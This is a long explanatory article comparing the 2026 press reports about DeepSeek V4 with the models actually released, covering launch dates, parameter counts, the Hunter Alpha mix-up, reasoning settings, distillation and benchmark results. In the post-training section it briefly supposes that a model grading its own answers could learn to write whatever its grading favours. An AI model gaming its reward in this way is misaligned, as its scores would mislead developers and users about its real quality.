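# DeepSeek V4: what was reported before its launch and what was released

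## DeepSeek, the reports about V4 and the date it appeared

DeepSeek V4 is a family of large language models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. A preview came out on 24 April 2026 as two models: V4-Pro, the larger, and V4-Flash, which is smaller and cheaper to run. Finished versions of both followed that summer. For three and a half months before the preview, news outlets cited unnamed sources on V4's launch date, its size, the chips it would run on and what it could produce. Some of these claims proved correct and others did not, and it helps to know where each one started.

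Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns the company and paid for its early work. DeepSeek owes its fame to two models, V3 and R1. It released V3 in December 2024 and said it had trained the model on just $5.6 million worth of processors, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a "joke of a budget" (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). R1, which was built on V3, followed in January 2025 and matched OpenAI's equivalent model. Investors began to doubt that AI needed as much expensive hardware as they had assumed, and US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value at one point. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost more than $500 billion in a day, the biggest one-day loss in market history according to The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited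 AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026).

DeepSeek kept releasing models after that. Its developer site lists revised versions of V3 and R1 in the spring of 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 on 1 December (DeepSeek, 2026). The press treated all of these as incremental updates. So when reporters wrote in early 2026 of DeepSeek's first major model in more than a year, they meant the first since R1, and expectations had been building since then.

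### What the specifications measure

A language model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, which Gordon describes as "tunable knobs within a neural network". Training changes them little by little to improve the model's output. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and V4-Flash has 284 billion.

That total can mislead, because V4 uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes both models as mixtures of experts, a design in which a layer of the network holds many small sub-networks called experts. When a token (a word or a piece of a word) reaches the layer, a routing step scores how well each expert suits it and sends it only to the few with the highest scores. A few separate, shared experts process every token. In V4's first several layers,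 DeepSeek replaced the scoring with a fixed rule that picks experts based only on which token has arrived.

A model of this kind therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number that are active, meaning used for any given token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3 per cent, are active. V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. The total determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, while the active count roughly determines how much calculation each token takes. When a newspaper gives a single figure for a model's size, that figure is nearly always the total, which isn't enough to work out what the model costs to run.

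A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once, counting both the user's text and its own answer. V3 had a window of 128,000 tokens and V4 has one of a million, as 1News (2026) noted at the launch. By Gordon's conversion, a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Some launch-day stories reported a million words, which is a third too many in English. Long windows are hard to build because the standard design compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. V4's window is nearly eight times as long as V3's, which would have meant about sixty times as many comparisons if DeepSeek had kept that design.

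DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, to write out a long chain of working before answering. This improves results in mathematics and programming but uses extra tokens, so the user waits longer and pays more. V4 can answer with or without the working.

A multimodal model handles more than text. It may take in pictures or video, produce them, or both, and a model that can read a photographed receipt can't necessarily draw one. Several of the stories about V4 used "multimodal" to mean producing images and video, and The Independent explicitly defined it that way.

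DeepSeek publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download the learned parameters, alter them and run the model on their own machines. Journalists usually call the models "open-source", but strictly that term would also cover the training data, which DeepSeek does not publish.

### The reports, January to April

Few of the articles about V4 published before its launch contain original reporting. Most summarise another outlet's reporting, so the number of articles makes the claims look far better supported than they were.

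The first original report came from The Information, a subscription technology news site. On 9 January 2026 it wrote, citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan, that DeepSeek would launch V4, a model with strong coding abilities, "in the coming weeks". Most readers will have read the story secondhand in Reuters' *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*, which gave the date as mid-February. Reuters repeated two more of The Information's claims: that tests by DeepSeek employees suggested V4 could beat Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at coding, and that V4 had made a breakthrough in handling very long coding prompts. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to its request for comment. Its summary gives no parameter count and does not mention images or video, which came up in later reports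 from other sources.

Mid-February coincided with the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. Lyall, in *DeepSeek readies V4 model as Chinese AI challenger targets coding supremacy*, noted the precedent of R1, which DeepSeek had released just days before the previous year's holiday, when Western technology firms were making little news. Lyall also passed on the caveat that the timing was not final, which many retellings left out.

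The Lunar New Year passed without the release of V4. In late February, Reuters reported, citing two sources familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but had left out Nvidia and AMD. On the release date, Reuters wrote only that people had expected the model around the Lunar New Year, and it listed DeepSeek among several Chinese firms likely to show new models that month. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond. This was the second independent report on V4, but it was about chips and did not corroborate what The Information had written on coding.

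The next report, from the Financial Times, shaped most of what the public believed about V4. Again citing two people, the newspaper wrote that DeepSeek was about to release V4 as a multimodal model that would generate pictures, video and text, and that it had worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to tune the model for their hardware. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model* is the fullest summary of the report. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times also reported that DeepSeek had timed the launch to precede the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's parliament and its political advisory body, which began on 4 March. A launch just before the meetings would have helped to establish DeepSeek as a national champion in AI.

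The Financial Times story dates from the end of February, although much of the coverage of it ran in March. PYMNTS dates it to Friday 27 February and Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, to 28 February, probably because of time zones. The following week, TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, wrote that DeepSeek planned to release V4 "this week", as did The Independent on a page timestamped 3 March. The Independent also included Reuters' reporting about chipmakers, making two stories from different sets of sources look like one. Several articles from the first week of March say that a multimodal model would arrive within days, but their claims about images, video and the release date all come from the same two people.

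Nobody outside the three newsrooms can tell whether those two people were also sources for The Information or Reuters. Each outlet had two sources, so the reports could rest on anywhere from two to six people, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

V4 did not launch in March. DeepSeek's own list of releases shows none between V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and the V4 preview on 24 April 2026. The blog DeepSeek TechPulse (2026), in *DeepSeek AI Latest Updates March 2026*, repeated a claim from Chinese technology media that a "V4 Lite" had appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March, and marked it as unconfirmed. DeepSeek's list has no model of that name. That does not rule out the claim, since the list also omits at least one real update from later in the year, and a company can test a model on its website without announcing it. But a blog's repetition of an unconfirmed sighting is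 too weak a basis for an account of V4.

In April the reports became more frequent and began to prove correct. On 3 April The Information wrote that V4 would arrive "likely in the next few weeks" and would run on Huawei's latest chips. The news agency AFP repeated this the following week in *Waiting for DeepSeek*. It added that The Information had drawn on five people with direct knowledge of large orders for Huawei chips, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed to prepare for the launch. Those five people were sources on the chip orders and may not all have known the launch date.

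AFP also repeated a claim that had started with two unnamed people in February, and treated it as general knowledge. Its article described V4 as "said to be multimodal, meaning it can generate text, pictures and video", without naming a source.

On 8 April DeepSeek added a "quick mode" for everyday conversation and an "expert mode" for hard problems to its website. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026) reported widespread speculation that expert mode was running a light test version of V4, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. Two weeks later the company offered V4 through expert mode, so it may have added the modes to prepare for the launch, whichever model expert mode was running on 8 April.

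The most specific prediction, and the first to name the right part of the right month, came on 10 April from the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji. It reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told staff in an internal communication that V4 would launch in late April. It also said the model would have a trillion-parameter scale and a context window of about a million tokens. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* relayed the report in English. DeepSeek made no public response. Unlike the earlier reports, which relied on an unnamed person describing a plan, this one relied on the founder's own words, though at second hand and through a leak.

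Finally, on Sunday 19 April, Yifan Zhang, a researcher at Princeton University's AI lab, posted "V4, next week." on X. The next day, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) called a release that week highly likely. Zhang did not work at DeepSeek and gave no source, but the prediction was correct.

### The preview and the official release

DeepSeek released V4 on Friday 24 April, publishing the weights and technical report and giving developers access the same day. (Some American accounts say 23 April, because it was still Thursday evening there.) Near the end of its launch notice, DeepSeek asked readers to "rely only on our official accounts for DeepSeek news" and said that what anyone else said about the company did not represent its views. It did not single out or correct any report. The reminder was probably a response to the specifications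 others had reported over the previous four months, but it is not evidence that any particular claim was false, and several were true.

The notice and the technical report both call the release a preview. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, explains that a preview lets the company take in feedback from real use before it finalises the model. Although DeepSeek meant to replace the preview, it was a full release in most practical respects. Anyone could download it or pay to use it, and DeepSeek immediately began to move customers off its older models.

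On 29 June DeepSeek announced that the official version would arrive in mid-July, with better performance in mathematics, code and agent work, in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) reported the announcement. In all the coverage of V4, this is the only launch date that DeepSeek gave publicly, and the company missed it. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that the official V4-Flash appeared on 31 July without V4-Pro. V4-Pro followed on 13 August, about four weeks late, and DeepSeek's announcement of it (DeepSeek, 2026) does not mention July.

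Here are the predictions beside what happened.

| Who gave the date, and when | On whose word | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 9 January | Two people with direct knowledge | "Coming weeks"; mid-February in Reuters' relay | Preview about ten weeks after mid-February |
| Financial Times, 27–28 February | Two people | Just before 4 March | Preview seven weeks later |
| The Information, 3 April | Five people on chip orders; basis for the date unclear | "Next few weeks" | Preview three weeks later |
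| Chuangzhiji, 10 April, through CnTechPost | Liang's internal communication | Late April | Correct |
| Yifan Zhang, 19 April | No source given | The following week | Correct |
| DeepSeek, 29 June, through TechNode | The company itself | Official version in mid-July | V4-Flash on 31 July, V4-Pro on 13 August |

I think the last row of the table is evidence against calling the winter reports bad journalism.

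A wrong launch date is weak evidence against the rest of what a source claimed. The people who talked to reporters in January and February may well have described DeepSeek's plan accurately, and the plan may then have slipped. DeepSeek itself missed its target in July by two to four weeks, even though it knew its plans better than anyone and had already released the models once. Claims about what V4 could do deserve less leniency because, if Reuters was right, Chinese chipmakers already had a working version by late February.

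The official V4-Flash has the same architecture as the preview. DeepSeek attributed the improvement entirely to post-training, according to Caixin. TechNode (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had "retrained" the model, but the company only did more post-training, which it can do without changing the model's size or structure. In pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, a model learns from a vast body of text, which was 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. Post-training then makes the model useful. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first makes separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each learns from good examples and then by trial and error, with rewards for success. A single model then learns from all the specialists.

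The July update reached only developers who used V4-Flash through DeepSeek's API, the interface by which other programs call the model. The app, the website and V4-Pro did not change. For two weeks, the official V4-Flash was available alongside a preview of V4-Pro, until the official V4-Pro came out. Reuters noted in *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) that the cheaper V4-Flash had beaten the April preview of V4-Pro in several independent tests. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an entry in the chipmaker NVIDIA's catalogue of models, describes the official V4-Pro as superseding the preview and adding a module for speculative decoding, in which a quick helper drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them. Because the models changed between releases, a test score for "V4" means little without the month.

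### Explanations for the delay

DeepSeek did not explain the timing in its launch notice or describe V4 as late. Strictly speaking, V4 was not late, because the only release dates it had missed by then were ones that others had given. Every explanation in circulation comes from outside the company or from unnamed insiders.

Before the launch, AFP asked analysts about the wait, and two offered sensible guesses. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research thought that moving from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones would take "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, saw the wait as a sign of how hard it is to build advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best hardware.

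The most detailed account came after the launch from Zhou Xinyu of 36Kr, a technology news outlet in Beijing. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated part of it in *DeepSeek V4*. Zhou attributed V4's delay to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, and to changes in how the company made decisions. Zhou also reported "a relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025. According to one insider, DeepSeek was struggling to adapt to new chips at the time, its staff disagreed about the direction of training, and Liang had made demands that were hard to meet. In ChinaTalk's view, the pressure to prove the worth of Chinese chips probably led to a failed training run that set V4 back by months.

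This may be true without explaining the missed dates. A failure in mid-2025 would help explain the gap of more than a year between R1 and V4. But in January 2026, half a year later, The Information's sources still expected a launch within weeks. The cause of the delay from February to late April arose or came to light after that, and 36Kr's account, as translated, does not include it.

In May, CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, agreed with 36Kr in blaming the move to Huawei's chips, but expressly denied that "some mysterious training instability" had played a part. Neither source is ideal, because 36Kr relied on unnamed insiders and a state broadcaster has an obvious preference for a story about self-reliance over one about a failed run. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, devotes a section to reducing instability during training, and explains that the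 company modified one component because the original version often became numerically unstable when stacked in many layers. Instability was therefore a real problem at some point in the work, but it is common in models of this size, and the existence of a fix doesn't show how many weeks of delay the problem caused.

The chip explanation also has a problem. On launch day, Baptista and Wang of Reuters wrote that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used to train V4, and ChinaTalk concluded that it had still used Nvidia's. If so, DeepSeek spent at least some of the time before the launch trying to move training to Huawei chips, and either abandoned the move or never completed it.

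## Reported as general-purpose, unlike R1

Before its launch, V4 had a reputation as a general-purpose model, unlike R1, which was a reasoning model. No one can identify an original source for that contrast.

The Financial Times story of late February seems the most likely source of this description, but "general-purpose" does not appear in PYMNTS's summary of the story or in TechNode's shorter one, *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026). The full article may have used the phrase, in which case both outlets left it out. According to Hwang, The Information's January report described V4 as the successor to V3 and a next-generation flagship, which is similar but does not contrast V4 with R1.

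*DeepSeek V4 launch analysis*, a thinly sourced blog post from shortly before the launch, does use the term "general-purpose", but not to contrast V4 with R1. It predicts a family of models and calls the middle one "the flagship general-purpose model" to distinguish it from a compact version and a version for images. It also predicts that V4 will have a mode "comparable to R1's chain-of-thought capabilities".

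The idea that DeepSeek was turning away from reasoning most likely came from combining two accurate statements. V4 would succeed V3, a general model, and it would be the first big release since R1, a reasoning model.

After the launch, DeepSeek (2026) itself described V4 "as a general-purpose AI model" in a model card dated 27 April, which said it was suited to everyday uses such as answering questions and general agent tasks. The card's headings closely follow the European Union's template for documenting "general-purpose AI models", a legal category that covers nearly every large language model, including R1. DeepSeek probably took the phrase from the template, so the card is weak evidence about what makes V4 different from R1.

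### When V3 and R1 were separate

In January 2025 the contrast was clear, because V3 and R1 were separate models with their own parameters, and users chose between them. V3 answered straight away, while R1 wrote out its working first. Developers reached V3 as "deepseek-chat" and R1 as "deepseek-reasoner". R1 could also translate a letter or suggest a recipe, so the models differed more in how they answered than in what they could answer. For ordinary work, though, V3 was the sensible choice because it was faster and cheaper.

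DeepSeek gave up this arrangement in August 2025 with V3.1, a single model that could answer with or without writing out its reasoning. V3.2 did the same that December, though V3.2-Speciale, a variant for the hardest reasoning problems, was a partial exception. DeepSeek's list of releases has nothing under the R1 name after an update on 28 May 2025. When The Information first wrote about V4, DeepSeek's main model had offered both modes for more than four months.

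In April 2026, some analysts still expected DeepSeek to keep reasoning in a separate model. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 may launch this month* (2026), published that month, covered a test interface with new modes. The analysts it cited thought the Expert mode was probably tied to a deep-reasoning model and the Fast mode to a lightweight one. The article also still described the option in DeepSeek's app as "Deep Thinking (R1)".

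### One model, three settings

V4-Pro and V4-Flash both have three settings, which DeepSeek calls Non-think, Think High and Think Max in its technical report. The model answers at once in Non-think, writes out its reasoning first in Think High, and may reason for much longer in Think Max. All three settings use the same parameters.

V4 writes its reasoning between two special markers and puts its answer after the second. In Non-think mode, the closing marker is already in place, so the model goes straight to the answer. For Think Max, DeepSeek also adds an instruction at the start of the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. In that instruction, DeepSeek demands "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to test its logic against unusual cases and write down every hypothesis it rejects.

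DeepSeek also trained for each setting, because an instruction alone would not make a model reason well at length. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, it gave each setting its own length penalty and context window. The length penalty reduces the reward as the output grows, so extra working raises the reward only if it improves the answer enough. The context window sets a hard limit on the length of the working. Think Max had a weaker penalty and a longer window than Think High.

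Developers using the API can turn thinking on or off. According to *DeepSeek-V4 Preview*, an unofficial English translation of the Chinese launch note, they can then set the effort to high or max, and DeepSeek recommended max for complex agent work. The chat website offered two modes at launch, Expert Mode and Instant Mode. DeepSeek did not explain in its English notice which model or setting each mode used, so Expert Mode was not necessarily Think Max.

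The best evidence against a split between V4 and R1 is in DeepSeek's launch notice. The names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" had once separated V3 from R1. DeepSeek kept both names working until 24 July so that customers' programs would not break, but both now led to V4-Flash, with thinking off for the first and on for the second.

V4 also keeps its reasoning for longer than V3.2 did. V3.2 discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long task it had to reconstruct its progress. When V4 is using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, it keeps all its earlier reasoning, which the million-token window makes practical. In ordinary conversation it still discards earlier reasoning to save space.

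In August, DeepSeek advertised "flexible reasoning effort" for the official V4-Pro, but its own customers had only a month to use it. On 14 September, the company began redirecting API requests for V4-Pro to a newer model, V4.1-Flash, until a V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). Its list of releases showed no V4.1-Pro as of 13 November. V4-Pro's settings now matter mainly to people who run the downloaded weights or use the model through another company.

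### Many specialists, one student

Training one model to do everything is hard because training that improves one skill can damage another. DeepSeek addressed this with its specialist models, which cover following instructions as well as mathematics, coding and agent work. They all started from the base model, the version produced by pre-training. Each specialist is a complete model, unlike the small "experts" inside V4's layers.

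DeepSeek first fine-tuned each specialist on good examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The specialist generated several scored answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above their average more likely. DeepSeek calls this reinforcement learning method Group Relative Policy Optimization and had used it for R1.

Answers in mathematics or programming are easy to score because a program can check them, but an essay can't be checked that way. Developers usually collect many human ratings and train a second model to predict them as a number. DeepSeek instead had the model being trained grade answers against written criteria, and used reinforcement learning to improve its grading at the same time. The company reports that this needed only a small set of human annotations. A model trained this way could learn to write whatever its own grading favours, and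 DeepSeek's assurance that the scoring is "highly robust" doesn't rule that out.

Up to this point the process closely resembles the one for V3.2. In the next step, DeepSeek had trained V3.2 on different kinds of task in one mixed round of reinforcement learning. For V4 it replaced that round with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns from more than ten specialists. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself. The student attempts a task, and at each token the training compares its probabilities for every possible next token with a specialist's. If the student had studied only the specialists' answers, it would have had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

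*DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity that this training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the $N$ specialists, and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives to that specialist. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To compute it for a single token, take each possible token $v$, multiply the student's probability for it by the logarithm of the ratio between the student's probability and the specialist's, and add up the results:

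$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{E_i}(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the mathematics specialist gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. If the student gives them 50 per cent each, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms). If the student moves to 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

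The order of the two models matters because the student's probabilities set the weights. The penalty is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the specialist gives almost none, and much smaller when the student gives a low probability to a token that the specialist rates as likely. This pushes the student towards one good way of answering instead of an average of several.

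DeepSeek explains that the student should learn selectively from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics and the coding specialist for programs. The formula, read literally, applies every specialist to every answer. Earlier projects usually estimated the divergence from only the token the student had written, which takes fewer resources but gives noisy estimates that often make training unstable. DeepSeek computed the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To avoid storing all those probabilities for every specialist, it saved each specialist's last internal result and rebuilt the probabilities when needed.

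DeepSeek argues that distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed reinforcement learning or from merging the parameters of several models. That is plausible, but DeepSeek reports no experiment that trains the same model both ways, so it is hard to tell how much of V4's improvement came from this change. V4's reasoning came from its teachers, which included models trained to reason at length, much as R1 was.

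### How much the scores depend on reasoning

DeepSeek tested the preview of V4-Pro in all three settings. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | What it contains | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 | Problems from a student mathematics contest | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex | Contest problems that leading models had failed | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
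| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

On the mathematics contest, V4-Pro goes from solving about a third of the problems to nearly all of them. Almost all of that gain comes from turning reasoning on, and Think Max adds just 1.2 points to Think High. Think Max helps more on Apex, where the problems are harder. In science, reasoning cuts the share of wrong answers from 27 per cent to 10. It adds less than five points on MMLU-Pro, presumably because reasoning helps less when a question depends on recalling a fact. The SimpleQA-Verified result is odd given that explanation, since the questions mostly test recall and Think Max still scores almost 12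 points higher than Think High.

Without reasoning, V4-Flash scored 40.8 on the mathematics contest, nine points above V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many parameters. In Think Max, V4-Flash scored 94.8 and V4-Pro 95.2. For this kind of problem, the reasoning setting matters far more than the choice of model. The choice of model matters more for factual recall, where V4-Flash in Think Max scored 34.1 on SimpleQA-Verified, well below V4-Pro's score without reasoning.

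The test conditions changed with the setting, so these gaps do not measure reasoning alone. DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens of context in Non-think, 128,000 in Think High and 384,000 in Think Max, so some Non-think answers may have been cut off. In its standard mathematics prompt, DeepSeek also told the model to reason step by step, so even in Non-think the model could do some reasoning in its answer. For V4-Pro in Think Max, DeepSeek used a different mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof. Still, prompts and limits seem unlikely to account for most of a 63-point difference.

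DeepSeek relied on V4's reasoning when it presented the model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026), the company promoted "big advancements in reasoning and agentic tasks" at the launch. In its main comparison with other companies' models, it listed V4-Pro only in Think Max. V4-Pro's score of 95.2 on the mathematics contest in that comparison is between 94.7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while its score of 31.7 without reasoning would have been far below both.

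"General-purpose" was correct but almost uninformative, because V3 was general-purpose too. "Unlike R1" was misleading, because it is true only in that V4 can answer without reasoning step by step first. Readers who expected a quick all-rounder from this description, with hard problems left to a future R2, would have been wrong about V4's main strength. Index.vn's *DeepSeek previews V4 model as AI race heats up* reported that DeepSeek presented V4 on WeChat as the successor to V3, but in practice V4 also succeeded R1.

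## Reported at about one trillion parameters

Much of the coverage of V4 in the spring of 2026 gave its size as one trillion parameters, but the number does not seem to come from the main news reports. Reuters' summary of The Information's January story has no parameter count, and neither do TechNode's and PYMNTS' summaries of the Financial Times' reporting.

### Where the figure came from

In January, at least one company expected a much smaller model. Introl, which installs computing equipment in data centres, published two undated posts about V4 before the expected February launch. *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch*, which appears to be the earlier post, forecast "700B+" parameters with about 40 billion active, barely more than V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. The other post, *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance*,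 raised the total to one trillion and cut the active count to 32 billion, but gave no source for either number.

The earliest dated page with both figures is Digital Applied's blog post of 14 February, *DeepSeek V4: Engram Architecture, 1M Context & Coding Guide* (2026).

These figures may have originated in an older post, King's *What Is DeepSeek-V4 MoE?*, which described V4 as already released when it was not. The post has no date, but its comparison table is headed "Model (2025)". The entry for V4 reads "~1T / ~32B (est.)" and has the same footnote as the entry below it, for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, Moonshot built the Kimi K2 family on a design much like that of DeepSeek's V3. An estimate of V4's size based on Kimi K2 would therefore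 have produced the same numbers.

King and Introl also both wrote, incorrectly, that V4 would send each token to 16 experts. The released model sends each token to six, plus one shared expert. Two writers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so one probably copied the other or both used the same source. King's post is undated, so it is unclear which came first.

In March, the figure began to appear alongside better reporting. Skila AI's *DeepSeek V4: China's Trillion-Parameter Multimodal AI Arrives* (2026) mentioned the trillion parameters in the same paragraph as the Financial Times story about images, video and Chinese chips, so a reader would naturally have assumed that the newspaper had reported the size too.

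Chuangzhiji's report of 10 April, which CnTechPost relayed, was the first story with an apparent source inside DeepSeek to mention the size. It is unclear whether the founder's internal message gave the size or only the launch date. A day later, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) gave roughly one trillion parameters in total and 32 to 37 billion active, without naming a source. The ends of that range match the active parameter counts of Kimi K2 and V3, so it looks like two guesses joined together.

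Chuangzhiji's wording, "trillion-parameter scale", was safer than Gizchina's because it gives an order of magnitude, which 1.6 trillion fits. DeepSeek also writes of "trillion-parameter" models when it discusses V4 in its technical report.

### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March a free model called Hunter Alpha, with no stated developer, appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. Its profile page listed one trillion parameters and a context window of up to a million tokens. People expected both of V4, so for a week the listing seemed to support the trillion figure.

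Reuters investigated the chatbot in a story that NDTV published as *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*. In reply to questions, it called itself a Chinese model that had learned mostly from Chinese text. It gave May 2025 as the cut-off for its training data, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Asked who made it, the chatbot would not say and answered, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length."

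Engineers disagreed about whether Hunter Alpha was V4. Daniel Dewhurst thought the way the model reasoned was the strongest sign that DeepSeek had built it, because "reasoning style is hard to disguise". Dewhurst also pointed out that its size and context window matched V4 specifications that had circulated since early in the year. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because its token-related behaviour and architectural patterns differed from those of DeepSeek's existing systems. If Ozkul meant the way the model split text into tokens, this was a good test, because DeepSeek kept V3's method for V4 and added only a few special tokens.

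Ozkul was right. On Wednesday 18 March the phone and electric-car maker Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", its own model for agent work. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* carries Reuters' second story, which covers the announcement. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo team, called the launch "a quiet ambush". Luo is a former DeepSeek researcher who worked on R1, which may be why the model's reasoning looked familiar. Xiaomi's shares rose as much as 5.8 per cent on the news, according to Reuters' *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026).

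Companies often test models anonymously in this way to get feedback that isn't influenced by their name. In February the Chinese firm Zhipu AI had put a model on OpenRouter as Pony Alpha, and five days later it confirmed that the model belonged to its GLM-5 system. Hunter Alpha's profile page warned that the provider logged everything users typed and might use it to improve the model. The MiMo team put Hunter Alpha's total usage at more than a trillion tokens.

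People connected Hunter Alpha with V4 partly because they expected V4 to have a trillion parameters. Anyone who accepted the connection could then cite Hunter Alpha's profile page as evidence of V4's size, so the guess could seem to confirm itself. Xiaomi's announcement removed that evidence, but articles kept repeating the number. The active parameter counts would not have matched either, since awesome-ai-radar's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Pro Revealed as Mystery Model Hunter Alpha After Topping OpenRouter Charts* gives MiMo-V2-Pro 42 billion, not the 32 billion reported for V4.

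Kimi K2 and MiMo-V2-Pro both had about a trillion parameters, so even someone without inside information could reasonably have guessed that the next big model from a leading Chinese company would too.

### The sizes DeepSeek released

The table sets the rumour beside V3.2 and the two models that came out in April.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
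| V4 as rumoured | About 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

The rumoured total of about one trillion parameters was more than a third below V4-Pro's actual total and three and a half times V4-Flash's. V4-Flash is less than half the size of V3.2, but none of the articles that gave the trillion figure suggested that a main V4 model might be smaller than its predecessor.

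Some people expected a second model. Introl's earlier post listed a "V4 Lite" alongside the flagship, and Gizchina also mentioned a V4-Lite. The website remio put the "V4 Lite" in the unconfirmed 9 March sighting at about 200 billion parameters. That is 30 per cent below V4-Flash's actual size, a slightly smaller error than the one for the flagship. The smaller error may have been luck, because nobody has shown that the model in the sighting was V4-Flash.

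V4-Pro was the largest open-weights model when it came out. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison compared it with Kimi K2.6, at 1.1 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.1, at 754 billion, in *DeepSeek V4—almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price* (2026). The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* ranked the three models in the same order. V4-Pro remained the largest for about three months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

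Sites differ slightly on the size of the same model. Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that Hugging Face, the site where most open-weights models are published, listed the official V4-Pro at 1.7 trillion parameters when DeepSeek released it in August. The extra parameters probably belong to the speculative decoding module that came with that version. Willison's launch-day post likewise lists V3.2 at 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion.

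SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, from September, with 552 billion parameters and another 196 billion in a separate memory. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

### Counting the parameters

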